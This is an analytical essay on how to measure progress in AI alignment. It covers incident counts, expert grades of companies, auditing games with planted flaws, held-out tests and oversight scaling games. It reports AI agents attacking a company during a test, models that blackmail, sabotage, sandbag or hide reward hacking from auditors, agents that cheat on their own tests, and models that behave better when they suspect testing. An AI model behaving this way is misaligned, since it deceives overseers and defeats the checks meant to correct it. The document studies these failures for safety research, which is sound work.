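The published number doubles in both versions of year 2. In one, the agents misbehave half as often per task as before. In the other, they are no better and the company misses more of what they do. A reader who knew only the two totals might conclude that the agents had become more dangerous. If danger means risk per task, that is wrong in both cases, though total harm would still have risen because there were more incidents.

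OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the cases were from May or June. The agents may have behaved worst in those months, but OpenAI may also have been watching more closely then, or may not have finished investigating later cases. We can't tell from the total how many tasks the agents carried out, or how many cases OpenAI missed or decided not to publish. We also can't use it to rank OpenAI below a company that has published no cases, because that company may just be less open.

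It is also unclear what counts as one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so the attack could count as one incident or as 1,200. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement, so the victim may be the first to disclose an incident.

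Records from outside the companies vary widely in size because people collected them differently. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions, and 25 of these involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 cases, drawn from public user complaints that were not verified. An AI classifier sorted these cases, rating 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Neither collection shows how common misbehaviour is, but METR's is better for studying serious cases in detail, and the larger one is better for finding out what users complain about.

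Controlled tests are better for measuring frequency because the testers know how many attempts they made. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI could repeat the exercise with newer models to see whether that share falls, although a model's suspicion that it is being tested might affect the result.

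A single incident can still be very informative. If a company says its agents can't leave a test environment, one verified escape disproves the claim, even if we don't know how many test runs there were.

### Grades for companies

Expert grades are small surveys, even though they look like measurements. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven volunteer experts graded nine AI companies. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

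This panel has the same sampling problems as any small panel. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its reviewers include the founders of two advocacy groups, Encode and Evitable. A panel of seven economists or software engineers might have given quite different grades. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their grades reduces error only about as much as averaging two and a half independent opinions would.

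Small differences between editions are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. If all seven reviewers count equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one of them had raised its overall mark by 0.14, less than half the distance between neighbouring grades.

A company's grade can also stay the same while its practices change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic was one of these companies, but its overall grade was a C+ in both editions.

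How much a company discloses can affect its grade. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and answering the questionnaire gives reviewers more evidence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the questionnaire for the first time for the December 2025 edition. Openness is valuable in itself, but a company that starts answering the questionnaire may get a better grade without making its models safer.

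The overall grade also combines largely unrelated matters. The area closest to alignment, existential safety, has only four indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in it, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Even these grades concern what companies are doing about the danger, so a low one could mean that a company is ignoring good research or that there is no good research to use. The index is a useful record of what seven informed people think of company practices, and it names them so that readers can judge their expertise and interests, but it doesn't measure how much alignment research has achieved.

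### Results that people didn't want

Tests have an advantage over opinions because their results can show their own makers to be wrong. *Safetywashing* found that ETHICS, among other benchmarks, tracks capability. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study, and Steven Basart, one of its lead authors, had both helped create ETHICS. Anthropic's own sandbox test produced the 39% for Mythos 5, a figure that a company would be unlikely to invent to promote a model.

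Other people can also repeat a test. Wang and colleagues abandoned the trade-off they thought they had found after running the same benchmarks on 11 more models. Desai and colleagues released all their models' answers and scores, so anyone with a new benchmark can check what it has in common with the old ones. When surveys disagree, it is much harder to tell a change of opinion from a change in who answered.

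Publishing results makes bad ones harder to hide, provided testers publish all of them. Gray Swan says it does, and it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. But most public safety data comes from the developers themselves, who have an even stronger interest in good results. Readers can't check Gray Swan's private scenarios for mistakes, but publishing them would let developers train on the test.

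## What would a more reliable measure of progress look like?

A good measure of progress would tell us whether alignment methods work, and whether they will keep working as models become more capable. It should meet six requirements:

- Someone should know the right answer in advance, because otherwise a test that finds nothing looks the same as a model with nothing to find.
- Someone other than the developer should run the test, because the developer benefits from a good result and may overlook its own mistakes.
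- The result should not depend on general capability, because a model can score better just by knowing more.
- The test should be informative even if the model suspects it, because a model that behaves well during tests may behave differently elsewhere.
- Researchers should predict the result beforehand, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards.
- Testers should repeat the measurement on new models, because a method that works this year may fail next year.

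None of the measures below meets all six. Few alignment tests meet even the second, although outsiders can find things that developers miss. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other people try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again to narrow this range, because they now know the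 answer.

AI auditors can start afresh on each attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent solved Marks's game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the copies' attempts had been independent and Anthropic could always recognise a correct answer, four copies would have been enough to reach that rate, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is about 0.43. Probably the copies made many of the same mistakes, or the pooling lost some correct answers.

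Marks's game had no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Auditors received five models and had to say which were sandbagging, or hiding how capable they were. They classified only one correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In a second round they could also retrain the models, and they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

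Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a task restored its full performance on that task. The training also improved some harmless models, so it didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. A measure that counted only correct diagnoses would not have included this successful remedy.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another game a month later, in which a researcher at Anthropic had two hours to tell three models trained to sabotage the company from two harmless ones. The researcher classified all five correctly. An AI auditor had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher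 found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The improvement from two out of five to five out of five doesn't show that auditing got better in a month. Taylor's sandbaggers were trained to fool auditors, while Treutlein's saboteurs made no special effort to hide, and some wrote that they meant to sabotage Anthropic. The same audit may also work less well on newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

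Measuring progress requires repeating the same test with better methods. Sheshadri and colleagues made this possible by releasing 56 models with planted flaws. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each flaw in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

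The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI system to write many different snippets of text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting the model's internals did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have. The scores also depend on the agent's skill. One tool let the agent ask the model to continue a text without help from a second AI system, but the agent never did so in two thirds of the attempts where it had that option. A future rise in the scores could therefore come from better tools or a better agent, and researchers would have to change one at a time to tell which.

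### What planted flaws leave unknown

Auditors who find most planted flaws may still miss most natural ones. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, we can estimate how many there are:

number of natural flaws ≈ natural flaws found / share of planted flaws found

Suppose auditors find 30 of 40 planted flaws, or 75%, and also find six natural flaws that nobody planted. If they find natural flaws at the same rate, there are about eight in total and they have missed two. But if they find only 25% of natural flaws, there are about 24 and they have missed 18. We can't determine from the auditing game which estimate is closer to the truth.

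How researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how hard it is to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. The easiest models had learned their flaw from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from conversations demonstrating it and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

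Natural flaws could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Auditors in a game also have some idea of what they are looking for, whereas researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. But Taylor's team trained its models directly to underperform. A model that developed this habit by itself might first have to reason about when to underperform, and auditors could read that reasoning.

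Auditing games are better at showing that an audit is bad than that it is good. If auditors can't find flaws that their colleagues planted, we have little reason to trust them when they report that a new model has none.

### Tests kept out of training

A developer can also check whether a method works in situations unlike those it was designed for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. The table shows how often the model still did these things after each kind of training. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

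| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets produced about equally good results on this test. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had barely improved the audit results. The model trained on advice did best, although its dataset was far smaller and never put it in the situation used in the test.

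Adding reasons to the answers cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%, even when the dilemmas resembled the test. But the models trained on those answers still did worse in the broader audit than the one trained on advice, so the choice of situations seems to have mattered too. Training on other material very unlike the test also worked. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

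These results change how we should interpret one of the field's best-known successes, the near-disappearance of blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helped make Jan Leike optimistic. Kutasov and colleagues report that this came from training the model on dilemmas like those in the test. In situations very different from those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way. The blackmail score alone would have made the two models look about equally safe.

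Seven months later Lindsey, whose team studies the internals of Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's findings, since "often" allows for some methods that generalise well. Kutasov and colleagues also worked mainly on older and smaller models, and warn that their methods may become less effective as models improve. Both assessments suggest that developers should have to show that a method generalises, rather than assume it.

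Kutasov's tests meet the requirement for repetition better than the requirement for independence. Anthropic can run them on every new model, and the team chose training data unlike the test partly so that the test would stay useful. But Anthropic also designed the training, the test and the broader audit, so any kind of misbehaviour its staff failed to imagine could be missing from all three.

### Predicting the result first

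Researchers could state in advance how likely a safety method is to work. The team behind an experiment would publish the model, the test and the result that would count as success. Other researchers would then estimate the probability of success, and an independent group would run the test. After many experiments, the forecasters' Brier score would show how well the field understands its methods. Researchers have tried a small version of this with six AI safety experiments, and the forecasts were poor.

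A falling Brier score wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers understood more, because the questions might have become easier. The score therefore needs to be compared with what someone would get by always forecasting the overall pass rate. If 30% of new methods pass their tests, always answering 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Someone who can also tell which half of the methods have a 10% chance of passing and which half have a 50% chance can expect to score 0.17. That understanding is useful, but the 0.04 advantage is small enough for luck to hide. Even if the results are independent, it takes about 70 tests for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

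The forecasters also must not pick the tests themselves, because they could then register only safe predictions. For the same reason, readers should see the forecasts as well as the score. If everyone gave a method a 95% chance of working and it worked, they learned very little from the experiment.

Companies sometimes publish safety goals that look like registered predictions. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) includes one dated 19 February. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It described how it would judge success and expressed "moderate confidence". In October it announced that it had met the goal.

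This is more specific than most public statements about AI safety, but nobody can calculate a Brier score from "moderate confidence". The score would be 0.20 if it meant 55% and 0.04 if it meant 80%. Anthropic also judged the result itself and could make success more likely by putting more people on the project. The goal concerned misuse by people rather than alignment, but the same format would work for a claim about deception.

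### Can the overseer keep up?

A measure of progress in scalable oversight should account for how much stronger the supervised system is than its supervisor. An early proposal, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), compared people using an unreliable AI assistant with the same people and the assistant each working alone. People using the assistant did best, but this result does not show whether the combination would still help with a much stronger assistant.

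Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the difference in strength part of the measurement. They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model separately in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the deceiver's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability:

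p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about one game in eleven when the deceiver is 400 points ahead.

These ratings describe skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues also used each model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. They found that skill often rises in a straight line with general ability, although it must level off when a model is too weak to play or too strong to improve. If the overseer has general ability g and the deceiver is stronger by Δ, then on the straight part of the lines:

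D = c + (m_D − m_O) × g + m_D × Δ

Here m_D and m_O are the rates at which deceivers and overseers improve at the game as they become more capable, and c is the deceiver's head start. The last term is the disadvantage of overseeing a stronger system. The middle term is the effect of both sides improving while the gap between them stays the same. Overseers fall further behind with every generation if m_D is larger than m_O, and catch up if it is smaller.

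The answer differed from game to game. In debate, judges improved as their general ability rose, but debaters hardly did. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, the deceivers improved faster than the overseers. Engels and colleagues then estimated the overseers' chance of success against a system 400 points ahead of them in general ability. They assumed the overseers could divide the gap into smaller steps, with each system helping to oversee the next.

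| Game | What the deceiver tries to do | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of a false answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among the other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from its developer in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, but that is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, an overseer who guessed would almost never win.

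The estimates for dividing the gap into steps come from a model that assumes each step is independent. Every step also has to succeed, so if each has a 90% chance, five in a row have only a 59% chance. The deceivers were ordinary language models told to play a part, and escaping in a story is very different from escaping in reality. In the code game, stronger models were more likely to write malicious code that worked but were no better at hiding it, so the slope for deceivers partly measures programming ability.

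The percentages are therefore poor estimates of real risk, but the approach could still show progress. Researchers could play the same games every year with the same size of gap and the oversight methods available at the time. If overseers won more often, the methods might have improved, or the models might just have become more capable, which is enough to help the overseer in games like debate. Researchers could also run the old methods on the new models to see how much of the improvement came from the models.

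### A scorecard for one claim

Suppose a company announces that a new training method makes its model less deceptive. It gives an outside laboratory two copies of the model, one trained with the method and one without. The laboratory also trains a second pair of copies to lie about certain topics, so that it knows which answers are lies. The company then applies its method to one copy in this second pair. The numbers in the table are invented.

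| Measure | Without the method | With the method | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in the company's own test | 20% | 4% | The method works in situations like those used for training |
| Deception in the laboratory's held-out test | 20% | 12% | Only half of the improvement carries over |
| General capability score | 71 | 70 | A change in general ability probably doesn't explain the improvement |
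| Deception in real tasks, replayed | 22% | 14% | Suspicion of a test probably doesn't explain it either |
| Planted lies that the held-out test catches | 75% | 50% | The remaining lies are harder to detect |
| Planted lies that a weaker overseer catches | 55% | 25% | This problem is worse when the overseer is weaker |
| Deception in the held-out test, next year's model | 18% | 15% | The benefit may be shrinking |

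The planted lies make the biggest difference. If the held-out test catches 75% of them without the method, the 20% it found implies a true rate of about 27%. If it catches only 50% with the method, the 12% it found implies a true rate of 24%. The company could truthfully say that deception fell by four fifths in its own test, even though the true rate fell by about a tenth and most of the apparent improvement came from lies the test no longer caught. This calculation assumes that natural lies are as easy to catch as planted ones and that the test never mistakes an honest answer for a lie.

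Registered forecasts would show whether anyone had expected the result. Suppose the typical researcher had given a 30% chance that deception in the held-out test would fall by at least a quarter. It fell by 40%, so that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One such miss proves little, but a series of them would show that researchers don't yet understand which methods carry over to held-out tests.

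Replaying real tasks is the most promising way to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simulated AI company to test whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly and colleagues). AISI reports that when it replayed real tasks through its testing software, models couldn't reliably distinguish the replays from the originals. Models could still recognise, to some extent, scenarios written to test safety, and a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success.

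Researchers can also try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that removed a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. The model's measured misalignment rose from 0% to 8%. This suggests the original score understated its misalignment, although changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its suspicion.

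### When the measure becomes a target

Any published indicator gives people a reason to improve the number without improving what it is supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did when Anthropic trained models on dilemmas that resembled its own test. Automated researchers can also game a measure. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to fix ten alignment failures, it found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It had recently learned that its agents could cheat by fetching the answers to a test or reporting only their best results.

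*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposed that Google DeepMind's interpretability team measure its progress by experimental feedback, and recommended that researchers try to break their own measures. A reviewer objected, asking how researchers would notice that a measure had stopped tracking the real goal, who should try to break the measures, and when.

One way to measure progress more reliably is to compare results on the published test with results on another that developers never see. In the scorecard, deception fell by 16 points in the company's test and by eight in the held-out one, which suggests that the company has been optimizing for its own test. But the best methods that Anthropic's agents developed on public benchmarks also worked on benchmarks withheld from them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic didn't check whether the benefits would survive extensive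 further training on other tasks.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model that are all deceptive 12% of the time, and tests each in 200 held-out scenarios. The version that does best will typically score about 8% by luck alone. If the company releases that version and publishes its score, it will seem to have cut deception by a third. Testing the chosen version again on new scenarios would remove this bias.

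An outside group could write new scenarios and plant new flaws every year, and keep the answers secret. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare, because one year's test might be easier than another's. To account for this, the group could keep a few old models and run each new test on them too. If an unchanged model scored better, the new test would be easier than the last.
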